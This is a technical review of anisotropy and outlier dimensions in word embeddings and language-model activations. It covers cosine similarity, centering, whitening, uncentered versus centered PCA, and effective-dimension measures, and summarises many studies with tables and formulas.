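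Mu, Bhat and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, showed that fixed word embeddings share a large mean, between a sixth and a half as long as a typical embedding. Their remedy subtracts the mean and then removes the top principal components as well:

v′ = (v − μ) − Σⱼ (uⱼ·(v − μ)) uⱼ

Here v is an embedding with d coordinates, and u₁ to u_D are the first D principal components, each of length 1. "All-but-the-Top" recommends a D of about d/100, or three components for embeddings with 300 coordinates. These components mostly encode how common a word is. Removing them made cosines between words agree better with people's ratings of how similar the words are.

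### Random words with a cosine near 1

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) found a more extreme case in language models. If activations pointed equally in all directions, the cosine between two random words would average 0. In GPT-2 it averaged about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and rose to almost 1 in layer 12, the last. BERT and the older ELMo also had averages above 0 in every layer after the input. Ethayarajh concluded that the activations occupy a narrow cone, and the field adopted the word "anisotropic" for this uneven spread.

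A high average cosine between random words makes other cosines hard to interpret. Ethayarajh measured how much a word's activation depends on its context by averaging the cosine between the same word's activations in different sentences (its "self-similarity"). If two random words have an average cosine of 0.99, a word with a self-similarity of 0.95 has activations that are less alike than those of unrelated words. Ethayarajh therefore estimated the random-word average separately for each layer and subtracted it from the self-similarity.

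This correction is hard to interpret when the baseline is high, because a cosine can't exceed 1 and so the corrected self-similarity can't exceed 1 minus the baseline. If the baseline is near 1, the corrected value will be close to 0 even for a word that has exactly the same activation in every sentence. Ethayarajh found a corrected self-similarity close to 0 in GPT-2's last layer and took this to mean that the activations there depend almost entirely on context, but a high baseline could also produce that value.

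### How one coordinate dominates

The average cosine depends on less of the data than it might seem. Let û be the activation u after unit-length scaling. For two tokens drawn independently,

E[cos(u, v)] = E[û·v̂] = ‖E[û]‖² = Σᵢ (E[ûᵢ])²

The average cosine is therefore the squared length of the mean of the scaled activations, and each coordinate contributes the square of its mean. A coordinate that averages 0.9 after scaling contributes 0.81. The spread of the scaled activations around their mean doesn't enter the formula.

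A high average does not by itself make cosine similarity useless. Suppose every activation has the same value B in one coordinate, and the remaining coordinates always have length r. Let c be the cosine between two tokens in the remaining coordinates, and let w = B²/(B² + r²). The full cosine is then

cos(u, v) = w + (1 − w)c

If B is 10 and r is 1, w is 0.99, and every cosine falls between 0.98 and 1. The constant offset distorts these values but leaves the pairs in the same order as they would be without the large coordinate. Subtracting a baseline isn't enough to recover c, because it removes w but leaves c multiplied by 1 − w.

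The ranking changes when the large coordinate varies between tokens. Two tokens with B = 10 and nothing in common elsewhere (c = 0) have a cosine of 0.99. If the first of them is instead paired with a token whose large coordinate is only 3 but which resembles it elsewhere (c = 0.5), the cosine is 0.96. The second pair is more similar outside the large coordinate but scores lower, because cosine similarity depends mostly on that coordinate.

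Timkey and van Schijndel measured both effects in four language models. They ran 85,000 tokens of Wikipedia through each model in 128-token pieces, drew 500,000 random pairs of embeddings, and calculated how much each coordinate contributed to the average cosine. To see which coordinates controlled the ranking, they deleted the largest contributors and recomputed the cosines of the same pairs. The squared correlation r² between the old and new cosines measures how much of the original variation remains without those coordinates.

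| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share from top coordinate | Share from top three | r² without top one | r² without top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 0.640 | 27.5% | 80.9% | 0.967 | 0.352 |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 97.2% | 0.819 | 0.232 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 88.9% | 0.046 | 0.048 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 94.5% | 0.566 | 0.301 |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 99.7% | 0.124 | 0.150 |
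| Word2Vec | 0.130 | 3.1% | 7.7% | 0.998 | 0.993 |
| GloVe | 0.104 | 10.5% | 29.6% | 0.987 | 0.954 |

The "cone" in these models lies along one to three coordinate axes. A narrower cone does not reliably mean that cosine similarity works worse. BERT has a lower average cosine than the other language models in the table, and so a wider cone, but deleting one of its 768 coordinates almost completely changes which pairs count as similar. In layer 11 of GPT-2, deleting the top coordinate does little because two others contribute almost as much, but deleting all three removes most of the original variation.

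Token position explains part of this. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, pairs of first tokens from different texts have an average cosine above 0.99. Pairs of tokens from other positions average 0.623 in GPT-2 and 0.564 in RoBERTa. Dropping the first tokens sharply reduces PC1's share of the variance in GPT-2, but the remaining tokens still share a large offset. An analysis of GPT-2 that uses cosines therefore has to account for both the offset and the spikes.

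### Agreement with human judgments

Timkey and van Schijndel then tested whether removing the distortion makes cosines more meaningful. They used 4,577 word pairs from four datasets in which people had rated similarity or relatedness. Because people rated the words outside any context, they averaged each word's activations over 200 to 500 sentences. For each layer, they calculated how well the models' similarities matched the human ratings, both without preprocessing and after each of four preprocessing methods.

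Standardization gave the most consistent improvement, helping in every layer of every model except the early layers of BERT. Centering alone helped in most models but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet. All-but-the-top with seven components generally worked, but not in the last layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2. Its results depended heavily on the number of components removed. Removing only one gave a stronger correlation in RoBERTa, but no number helped significantly in GPT-2's last layer.

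The fourth treatment was Spearman correlation, which replaces each value in an activation with its rank among that activation's coordinates. If a vector has 768 coordinates and the two largest are 1,000 and 3, they become 768 and 767, so an outlier can no longer outweigh everything else. Spearman correlation improved agreement with people in all layers of all four models, though often by less than standardization or all-but-the-top. Because it needs no statistics from other tokens, it is a good check when a sample is too small or too unusual to give a reliable mean.

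After preprocessing, the later layers matched human ratings about as well as the middle layers, and sometimes better. Several earlier studies had found that the last layers represent word meaning poorly, and had attributed this to those layers specializing in predicting the next word. The last layers did contain information about meaning, but a few coordinates had obscured it in the cosine similarities.

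Timkey and van Schijndel also set each coordinate in the last four layers to zero, one at a time, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the coordinates that dominated the cosine had almost no effect on predictions. The mismatch between a coordinate's influence on the cosine and its effect on predictions was smaller in BERT. They argued that similarity measures should correct for these coordinates because we learn little from them about how the model works. Their experiment supports this for cosines in the models they tested, but later work shows that the same coordinates can matter a lot for other purposes.

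### Where the shift in token embeddings comes from

The embeddings in a language model's vocabulary table also have a large mean. Biś, Podkorytov and Liu (2021), in *Too Much in Common*, argued that the embeddings have all drifted in a common direction rather than forming a narrow cone, and that a simple transformation restores isotropy. Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026), in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, summarize this finding by saying that the embeddings are nearly isotropic around their own center. A round cloud of points far from the origin looks like a cone when angles are measured from the origin. Subtracting the mean centers the cloud on the origin.

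Biś and colleagues traced the drift to the way training updates the table. When a model predicts the next token, it scores vocabulary item i by the inner product eᵢ·h, where eᵢ is the item's output embedding and h is the final activation. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities pᵢ. Gradient descent then changes eᵢ in proportion to

(δᵢₜ − pᵢ) h

where δᵢₜ is 1 for the correct token t and 0 for every other token. The correct token's embedding moves toward h, and all the others move the opposite way. Over many steps, Biś and colleagues argued, these shared pushes give the embeddings a common component.

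Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk showed that this explanation is incomplete. The probabilities add up to 1, so the updates add up to (1 − 1)h = 0. The update to the correct token's embedding cancels the combined updates to all the others, so plain gradient descent can't move the mean embedding. This also holds with momentum, which averages gradients over recent steps.

Adam stops the updates from adding up to zero because it divides each one by the square root of a running average of past squared gradients, called the second moment. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found that an embedding's second moment is roughly proportional to how often its token appears. If one token is 10,000 times rarer than another, Adam therefore multiplies its gradient by a factor about 100 times as large. Suppose the updates for three tokens are 0.4h, −0.3h and −0.1h, which add up to zero. If Adam multiplies them by 1, 2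 and 4 because the second and third tokens are rarer, they add up to −0.6h, and the mean moves.

To test this, they trained models with a modified optimizer, Coupled Adam, which uses the average second moment of the whole vocabulary for every embedding, so the updates add up to zero again. In a model with 125 million parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, the length of the mean embedding fell from 82% to 3% of the average embedding's length, and the correlation between cosines and human similarity ratings rose from 0.05 to 0.57. In a 2.6-billion-parameter model trained on 210 billion tokens, the mean fell from 41% to 14% and the correlation rose from 0.54 to 0.67.

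Since only the optimizer for the embeddings changed, this is strong evidence that Adam's second moment causes most of the shift. The evidence that anyone needs a new optimizer to get useful cosines is weaker, because Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk compared embeddings without subtracting their means. The gap might have been much smaller if they had centered the ordinary ones. Coupled Adam changed the larger models' loss only slightly, making it worse with a standard amount of training data and better with four times as much.

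Centering the output embeddings during training doesn't directly change the probabilities or the loss. Subtracting the mean embedding μ from every eᵢ lowers every score by the same amount, μ·h, which has no effect on the softmax output. Stollenwerk and colleagues centered the embeddings to make training more stable, because very large scores cause rounding errors. They trained models at seven learning rates and measured how far the loss rose, on average, above its best value. For their largest model, with 221 million parameters, centering after every step reduced this figure from 0.412 to 0.061. Centering activations inside the network is not guaranteed to preserve the loss, because they are normalized before the next computation and removing the offset would change the normalized values.

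The size of the shift varies greatly between current models. Shravan (2026), in *Kronecker Embeddings*, measured the input embedding tables of six of them.

| Model | Average cosine of random pairs, not centered | Length of mean embedding |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 0.45 | 2.18 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.05 | 21.99 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.02 | 0.19 |
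| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.01 | 0.25 |

Shravan describes GPT-OSS-120B as about 60 times more anisotropic than the other models, excluding SmolLM2. This compares the lengths of the mean embeddings, which depend on how long the individual embeddings are. GPT-OSS's average cosine of 0.05 implies that, if its embeddings were scaled to unit length, their mean would have a length of √0.05, or about 0.22. If the unscaled embeddings are all about equally long, a mean of length 22 then implies a typical length near 100. Despite the long mean, their directions are spread more evenly than those in Llama-3.2 or SmolLM2.

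The cosines fit the Adam explanation fairly well. The drift starts in the output embeddings, so it should reach the input embeddings mainly in models that use one table for both. SmolLM2, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3 share their tables and have average cosines from 0.06 to 0.45. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B keep separate tables and have average cosines of 0.01 and 0.02. These models differ in many other ways, and SmolLM2 is also by far the smallest, so the comparison is only suggestive. It also covers only input embeddings, and a model in which these are nearly isotropic can still develop enormous outliers in its residual stream in later layers.

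### Measures that disagree about isotropy

Whether centering makes embeddings isotropic depends on what isotropy means. The average cosine of random pairs tests only the mean. A long, thin cloud balanced around the origin has an average cosine of 0, although one direction accounts for nearly all the variance. If the data are lopsided, the average cosine can also be above 0 even though centering has made the mean 0. In the five-token example, the four ordinary tokens lie together on one side of the origin after centering, so two tokens drawn independently have an average cosine of 0.36.

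Mu and colleagues used a different measure, which Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk also report. It sums exp(c·eᵢ) over all embeddings for each eigenvector c of the uncentered second-moment matrix, then divides the smallest sum by the largest. The ratio is 1 if every c gives the same sum. A shared mean lowers the ratio, but so does making every embedding longer, which doesn't change cosine similarity.

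Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk trained models with versions of Coupled Adam that used different step sizes for the embeddings. The isotropy score ranged from 0.97 to 0.01, but the length of the mean embedding never exceeded 6% of the average embedding's length, and the correlation with human ratings stayed between 0.55 and 0.58. Embeddings that score as extremely anisotropic can therefore be about as good for comparing word meanings as those that score as isotropic.

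Rudman and Eickhoff (2023), in *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, reject both measures, on the ground that isotropy is a property of the covariance matrix and has nothing to do with the mean. They build on IsoScore, a measure from 2022 that compares the variances along the principal components. Their own version, IsoScore*, works on small samples and can serve as a training objective. Without the adjustment for small samples, its steps simplify to

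IsoScore* = (N − 1)/(d − 1), where N = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

N can be read as the effective number of directions the data occupy. If all d eigenvalues are equal, N is d and the score is 1. If only one eigenvalue is above zero, N is 1 and the score is 0.

Centering doesn't change this score because it doesn't change Σ, but excluding a few tokens can change it greatly. For the GPT-2 activations in which PC1 held 96.7% of the variance, N is below 1.07 and the score is below 0.0001. When the first tokens are excluded, PC1 holds 3.9%, so N must be at least 25 and the score at least 0.03. The sample also has to contain many more tokens than the activations have coordinates, or the estimated eigenvalues will be more uneven than the true ones.

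Rudman and Eickhoff used the new score, IsoScore*, to recheck CosReg, an earlier training penalty that lowers the average cosine and was meant to increase isotropy. In fine-tuned BERT, ALBERT and DistilBERT models, the penalty mainly shifted the mean of a single coordinate, and IsoScore* for the last layer was still only 0.004 to 0.007. Much of the literature on "restoring isotropy" therefore shows that removing a shared offset is useful for cosine similarity, but not that models or their activations would be better with equal variance in every direction.

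### Task information in a single coordinate

In *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023) tested whether outlier dimensions are only noise, which would make deleting them the safest treatment. They fine-tuned eight models on five tasks with two possible answers each, such as whether a film review is positive. In each fine-tuned model, they took the coordinate with the highest variance and looked for the best threshold for assigning one label to inputs with values above it and the other label to those below.

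In GPT-2, this rule was correct on 79.7% of examples on average, compared with 81.9% for the full model. On film reviews, the two were almost identical, at 91.7% and 91.8%. The rule also did well in ALBERT (80.1% against 85.4%), but much worse in BERT (69.4% against 83.6%) and RoBERTa (71.2% against 88.2%). Results could vary widely between tasks even within one model. In Pythia-410M, the rule matched the full model exactly on one task and was right less than half the time on another.

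Coordinates with higher variance generally gave better accuracy, but the highest-variance coordinate isn't always the most informative outlier. On a task about whether a sentence answers a question, predictions from BERT's highest-variance coordinate alone were 22% less accurate than the full model's, while predictions from the coordinate with the fifth-highest variance were only 0.6% less accurate.

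These experiments show only that an outlier dimension can carry important information in a fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning rewards a model for separating two labels, and a coordinate that already has high variance is a convenient place to do it. Rudman and colleagues found that the outliers present before fine-tuning usually remained afterward, which fits this explanation, but they didn't show that the same coordinates encoded the labels beforehand. Each of several coordinates could also do the task alone, so deleting one might barely reduce performance.

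Centering and standardization only shift or rescale a coordinate, so a threshold on it works just as well once its value is adjusted. Deleting the coordinate makes that threshold impossible to apply. All-but-the-top probably has nearly the same effect, because it removes the top principal components, and a coordinate with extreme variance lies close to one of them. For a fine-tuned classifier, standardization corrects the cosine without discarding a coordinate that may encode the model's decision.

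### Frequent tokens

Outlier dimensions in the last layer have a more general use, which is to favor frequent tokens. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, studied eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, including Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They gave each model 50,000 passages from Wikipedia and had it predict the next token. They counted a coordinate as an outlier if its value was among the most extreme 1% for at least half of the passages, and found between 4 and 38 outliers per model. Most of these were not outliers in earlier layers, and none met the usual criterion for massive activations.

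Setting these few coordinates to zero reduced accuracy by 5 to 19 percentage points in six of the eight models. In Pythia-12B it fell from 43.0% to 34.3%, and in Qwen-14B from 49.9% to 32.2%. Zeroing the same number of random coordinates never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 points. Zeroing the outliers also made the models predict a wider range of tokens. In Pythia-12B, the number of different tokens predicted across the passages rose from 7,504 to 11,116.

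Macocco and colleagues then kept only the outlier dimensions. Pythia-12B predicted only 195 different tokens, mostly very common ones such as "the" and "a", and was right 4.7% of the time. When they kept the same number of random dimensions instead, accuracy stayed below 0.1%. So the outlier dimensions push the model toward frequent words, which is a reasonable default because "the" and "a" alone make up 7.5% of the correct answers. When a rarer word fits the context, the other dimensions outweigh them.

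A constant offset is enough to produce such a default. The score of token i is Σₖ eᵢₖhₖ, so a coordinate k that always has the value B adds eᵢₖB to that score in every context. Training can make this amount larger for common tokens. In that case, centering a sample of activations would remove no information about any particular context, but zeroing the coordinate in the running model would remove the model's preference for common tokens. A constant offset probably explains only part of the result, because the values of many outliers also rose or fell with the frequency of the predicted token.

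The pattern has exceptions. OPT-13B and Gemma-9B lost less than half a percentage point when Macocco and colleagues removed their outliers. In OPT, the outliers' effects on the tokens they favor nearly cancel out. StableLM-12B lost 19 points, but it then predicted a smaller variety of tokens, and it got almost nothing right when only its outliers were kept. Puccetti and colleagues found that removing extreme coordinates from BERT made it predict more common words. BERT fills in blanks rather than predicting the next token, and they chose their outliers by another criterion, so the two results may concern different mechanisms.

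The results from GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant coordinates hardly affected predictions, are also compatible with these, since Timkey and van Schijndel removed one coordinate at a time from smaller models, while Macocco and colleagues removed up to 38 together. Each model has to be tested to see whether an outlier affects its output. Losing frequency information may even help when comparing word meanings, and all-but-the-top removes this information from fixed word embeddings. But removing it could also discard much of what explains why a model chose a particular next token.

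### Less isotropy and better classification

Rudman and Eickhoff tested whether more even activations would improve a model. They fine-tuned BERT, ALBERT and DistilBERT on nine tasks, adding a term to the loss that either raised or lowered IsoScore*. Raising it tended to reduce performance. Lowering it gave a better average result than ordinary fine-tuning in 21 of the 27 combinations of model and task, and tied with it in one.

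Most of these gains were below one percentage point, and many were no larger than the variation between training runs. The method also had two extra settings that could be tuned for each task, which may account for some of the advantage. The stronger evidence is that performance tended to fall as isotropy increased, most clearly in question answering, textual inference and sentence similarity. This suggests that forcing activations to be isotropic during fine-tuning is harmful. It doesn't show whether preprocessing a copy of the activations for analysis is harmful, because that leaves the model unchanged.

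A possible reason is that classification needs clusters. Mickus, Grönroos and Attieh (2024) argue in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* that a good linear classifier pulls points with the same label together and pushes different labels apart, whereas isotropy requires all points to spread out. They tested this by adjusting embeddings directly to fit four classification tasks. As the clusters became tighter, IsoScore fell, with correlations between −0.81 and −0.98. Similarity ratings instead need a gradual scale, which clusters disrupt by creating sudden jumps in cosine. This would explain why papers tend to favor isotropy when they test it on similarity ratings but often don't when they test it on classification.

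Mickus and colleagues go too far in concluding that data can't both be isotropic and have clear clusters. Four equally large, tight clusters at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) have the same variance in every direction, so their IsoScore is 1. The two properties conflict when there are few clusters in many dimensions. The centers of K clusters span at most K − 1 directions, so if the clusters are very tight, IsoScore in d dimensions can't exceed (K − 2)/(d − 1). With two labels and hundreds of coordinates, as in their film-review task, IsoScore must approach 0 as the clusters tighten.

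For the same reason, making such data isotropic afterward can make the clusters hard to detect with any measure based on distance. Whitening two equally large, tight clusters in 384 dimensions gives a variance of 1 to the direction that separates them, but also to each of the 383 directions that held only small differences within each cluster. The average squared distance between two points is then 766 if they belong to the same cluster and 770 if they don't.

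## Principal component analysis with and without centering

Principal component analysis normally begins by subtracting the mean, so a constant offset should not affect the result. But people often skip this step, sometimes by accident. Kim and You (2023) explain how this happens in *PCA, SVD, and Centering of Data*. The covariance matrix of data with 50,000 coordinates takes 18.6 gigabytes, so many programs instead use singular value decomposition (SVD), which works on the data directly. Functions that compute a covariance matrix usually subtract the mean automatically, but SVD functions don't, so the user must center the data first to get the same components.

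### How the mean changes the components

Uncentered PCA replaces the covariance matrix with the average of xxᵀ. Writing each activation as x = μ + (x − μ) and multiplying out gives

S = E[xxᵀ] = Σ + μμᵀ

The cross terms vanish because the deviations from the mean average to zero. For a direction w of length 1, uncentered PCA therefore maximizes

wᵀSw = wᵀΣw + (w·μ)²

This is the variance along w plus the square of the mean's component along w. When the mean is long, the second term dominates, and the first uncentered component w₁ turns toward μ. Comparing μ's own direction with all others shows how close w₁ must be:

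cos²(w₁, μ) ≥ 1 − (λ₁ − λ_d)/‖μ‖²

Here λ₁ and λ_d are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of Σ. If the mean is ten times as long as the standard deviation along PC1, the cosine between w₁ and μ is at least 0.99. Kim and You prove an equivalent condition. Sample size makes no real difference to whether the condition is met, because the eigenvalues in their version are sums over the data points and grow at the same rate as the sample. Kim and You, however, say that the condition becomes easier to meet as the sample grows.

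Honeine (2014), in *An eigenanalysis of data centering in machine learning*, shows how the two sets of eigenvalues fit together. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the eigenvalues of S in decreasing order, then

s₁ ≥ λ₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ λ₂ ≥ s₃ ≥ …

Centering can lower each eigenvalue no further than the next largest one, and the reductions add up to ‖μ‖². In results computed without centering, one large eigenvalue could come entirely from the mean. If there are two, the largest eigenvalue after centering, λ₁, must be at least as large as the second, so the activations vary strongly along some direction.

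Honeine also gives two bounds on the first components. One is s₁ − λ₁ ≤ (w₁·μ)², so if centering greatly lowers the top eigenvalue, w₁ must have a large component along the mean. The other is that the angle between PC1 and w₁ is no larger than the angle between PC1 and the mean. If PC1 points along the mean, centering hardly changes the direction of the first component. If PC1 is perpendicular to the mean, the two first components can be completely different under this bound.

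We can also work out exactly when the two analyses share a component. Let v be an eigenvector of Σ with eigenvalue λ. Then

Sv = λv + (μ·v)μ

so v is also an eigenvector of S only if it is perpendicular or parallel to μ. In the perpendicular case its eigenvalue stays the same, and in the parallel case it rises by ‖μ‖². The two analyses therefore share all their components only if the mean is zero or lies along one of the principal components. Even then the order can change, because the component along the mean moves up the list.

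Researchers often skip the first uncentered component, assuming it represents only the mean. This works well when activations vary little along the mean. It fails when the mean lies along PC1, the direction of greatest variance, because skipping the component then discards that variance too. This happens in the five-token example from the start of this report, where the mean is (300, 0, 0) and PC1 is the first coordinate. A researcher may well want to remove such a direction, but should know that doing so removes variance as well as the mean.

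### The case for each choice

The usual reason to center is that PCA should describe how data points differ, and their differences don't depend on where the origin is. Centering also makes reconstruction more efficient. Without it, the components have to describe the data's distance from the origin as well as its variation, which can use up a component.

The main reason not to center data is that the origin can be meaningful. Honeine mentions gene activity and images, where values can't be negative. For such data the first uncentered component has no negative coordinates, so we can read it as a typical profile, and centering loses this property. In other fields the distance from the origin is informative, or a method needs the mean. For example, one technique estimates the entropy of a distribution from the squared length of a mean, which centering would set to zero. Honeine considers the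 choice an open question.

Centering often makes little difference to PCA. Kim and You compared both versions on a dataset of 150 iris flowers with four measurements each. After they aligned the two plots, the overall shapes were very similar, although most of the points had shifted. In *Compressibility*, Mukherjee and Zhang (2022) used PCA to group cells by gene activity. Their first uncentered component was almost parallel to the mean, and PCA brought cells of the same type together about equally well with and without centering. Since they kept 25 components, using one for the mean had little effect.

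The origin also matters for transformer activations, because RMSNorm rescales each one according to its distance from the origin. Uncentered PCA is therefore reasonable for studying what a layer receives, including the part shared by all tokens. Centering is better for studying how tokens differ, but in many transformers it isn't enough.

### Spikes survive centering

Rare spikes barely move the mean, so subtracting it hardly affects them. If a fraction p of tokens has equally high spikes along some direction, and all other tokens are zero there, centering removes a fraction p of the spikes' contribution to S. This is less than 1% if one token in 128 has a spike.

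In the five-token example, the first coordinate is a constant offset across the four ordinary tokens. For those tokens alone, it accounts for 99.99% of the total squared length before centering and none of the variance afterward. When the fifth token is included, it accounts for 99.9997% of the total squared length before centering and 99.9995% of the variance afterward.

To measure how common this is, Delisle and Tan subtracted the mean from activations in the middle layer of each model and calculated how much of the remaining variance lay along PC1.

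| Model | PC1's share of variance, middle layer |
|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% |
| GPT-2 | 97.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.4% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 93.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 78.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.0% |

The share also depends on depth. In a separate experiment on Pythia-1.4B, Delisle and Tan found that PC1 accounted for 93% to 94% of the variance at layers 3 and 12 but only 11% at the last of the 24 layers. We would expect a drop this late if the final layers cancel the spikes, as they do in Llama 2. Vision models show the same problem. In DINOv2-base, PC1 accounted for 96.2% of the variance between image patches, but only about 4% when the model had register tokens to store the extreme values.

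### Low-entropy middle layers

Activations seem to collapse onto a few directions in the middle layers of language models and spread out again near the end. Researchers noticed this pattern, which they called a compression valley, before anyone connected it with spikes. One proposed explanation was that the middle layers discard information the model doesn't need.

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, showed that a single long activation is enough to produce the pattern. They took all the activations from one text, without centering them, and calculated the share pⱼ of the total squared length along each uncentered component. They then measured compression by the entropy

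H = −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ

which is 0 if everything lies along one direction and largest if all directions have equal shares. Let c be the first token's squared length divided by the combined squared length of all other tokens. Let α be the average squared cosine between the first token and the others, with longer tokens counting for more. Then

p₁ ≥ (c + α)/(c + 1)

The proof uses the direction of the first token. All of that token's squared length lies along this direction, as does a fraction α of the other tokens' squared length. The first principal component is the direction that captures the most total squared length, so it captures at least as much as the first token's direction does.

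For example, take a text of 128 tokens in which the first activation has length 50 and each of the others has length 1. The first has a squared length of 2,500 and the others' squared lengths add up to 127, so c is 19.7 and p₁ is at least 95%. The entropy can't be higher than 0.43, while the maximum for 128 directions is 4.85. It would be this low even if the other 127 activations were as spread out as possible, all pointing in perpendicular directions. Centering would hardly help, since it removes less than 1% of the first token's contribution.

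Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested this on about 7,500 math problems in six models with 410 million to 8 billion parameters. At the same layers, the first token's length rose, the entropy fell and attention sinks appeared. Layer-to-layer changes in the first token's length had a correlation of −0.9 with changes in entropy. In the middle layers of Pythia-410M, the entropy was almost the maximum that the formula allows, so the long token accounts for nearly all of the measured compression there.

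Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also removed the large activation that causes the compression. In Llama-3-8B, they deleted what the first layer's feed-forward network adds to the first token. The first token's vector then stayed within twice the length of the others, the attention sinks disappeared, and the entropy remained between 0.4 and 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. Some models, including Pythia-410M and Qwen2-7B, build up the large activation at several layers, and the compression disappeared completely only when the researchers intervened at all of them.

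This is strong evidence that spikes cause the low entropy. It is weaker evidence for the broader theory of Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues that the middle layers compress representations in general, keeping high-level context and discarding redundant detail. As the example shows, the entropy can collapse without any change in the tokens after the first. To find out whether those tokens have also become more alike, we would have to recompute the entropy without the first token. In GPT-2, PC1 loses nearly all of its dominance when first tokens are left out, so most of the apparent compression comes from the first tokens.

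The distinction matters when researchers use these measurements to choose a layer. *Cross-Species Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction from Genomic Foundation Models* (2026) reports the same combination of a strong first token and a collapsed spectrum at layer 11 of Evo, a DNA model. It recommends layer 10 instead, partly because that layer's activations occupy more dimensions. If the first token causes most of the collapse, excluding that token might make layer 11 just as useful.

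### Effective dimension

Researchers often summarize the eigenvalues as an "effective dimension", the number of directions that the activations really use. One measure is the number of principal components needed to reach a threshold such as 95% of the variance. Another is the participation ratio N, which is used to compute IsoScore*. All such measures depend heavily on PC1 when it is dominant. If PC1 has a share f of the variance, N must lie between 1/f and 1/f². In Pythia-1.4B, N is therefore below 1.2 at layer 12 and at least 9 at the last layer. This increase could occur because a few tokens lose their spikes, even if all the other tokens keep the same arrangement.

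The choice of tokens can also create differences between models. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) counted the components needed to explain between 50% and 95% of the variance at each layer. In GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5, the count fell sharply in the middle layers, where a handful of components explained 95% of the variance, but in Llama, Gemma and OLMo-2 it declined gradually. The sharp drop coincided with extreme activation values, which reached about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B.

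Llama does have such outliers. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues report that the first token's activation in Llama-3-8B is normally at least a hundred times as long as the others. PC1 holds 97% of the variance in Llama-3.1-8B when the sample includes every token, but Li and Subramani collected activations only from the words they were studying. Llama and Gemma have a special start token before each text, so the first-token spike never falls on one of those words. GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 have no start token by default, so the spike can fall on the first word of a sentence. This probably explains much of the difference between the two groups, though not the result for OLMo-2, which also has no start token by default.

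The collapse also didn't remove the grammatical information that Li and Subramani were looking for. In English, linear probes could still identify features such as tense and number with about 90% accuracy or better at nearly every layer. Effective dimension measures how the variance is distributed, and information can be easy to read from directions with almost no variance.

Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) treat effective dimension as a trait of the whole model and, in *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models*, propose reporting it alongside benchmark scores. They found that effective dimension dipped in the middle layers of all eight models they studied. Qwen-3B had a much lower participation ratio than Mistral-7B despite similar scores on a reasoning benchmark. They interpret this as a sign that the two models use different internal strategies. That may be true,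 but larger or more frequent spikes would also lower Qwen's ratio. The comparison would be more convincing if the gap remained after removing the tokens with the longest activations.

### A comparison of 21 multilingual models

A dominant component can also mislead researchers who use PCA only as a first step. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, compared four ways of measuring how much a language model shares internal representations across languages. They tested 21 models from five families, with 125 million to 14 billion parameters, on 1,012 sentences translated into ten languages.

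One of the four scores, which we can call the mixture score, uses PCA to keep enough components to cover 98% of the variance. It then fits a Gaussian distribution to each language's tokens in that smaller space. The score is the fraction of tokens that fit another language's distribution better than their own. A high score is supposed to mean that the languages overlap and so share representations.

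The other three scores use all the coordinates:

- Interlingual local overlap (ILO) finds each token's five nearest neighbors by cosine similarity and measures how often they come from other languages, and from how many.
- Average neuron-wise correlation (ANC) takes one coordinate at a time and correlates its values for the same sentences in two languages. It then averages the absolute correlations.
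- Centered kernel alignment (CKA) asks whether sentences that are similar to each other in one language are also similar in the other.

As an outside check, Holmström and colleagues trained each model on five tasks in English and tested it in the other languages. They call the average result the transfer score. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Components for 98% of variance | Mixture score | ILO | ANC | CKA | Transfer |
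|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-560M | 20 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 2 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| OPT-6.7B | 3,477 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 1,702 | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 2 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.65 |

The mixture score and ILO conflict most clearly for XGLM-4.5B, a model built to be multilingual. Its mixture score is as low as that of OPT-6.7B, which was trained almost entirely on English text, but its ILO is higher than BLOOM-7.1B's and it transfers nearly as well as BLOOM-7.1B.

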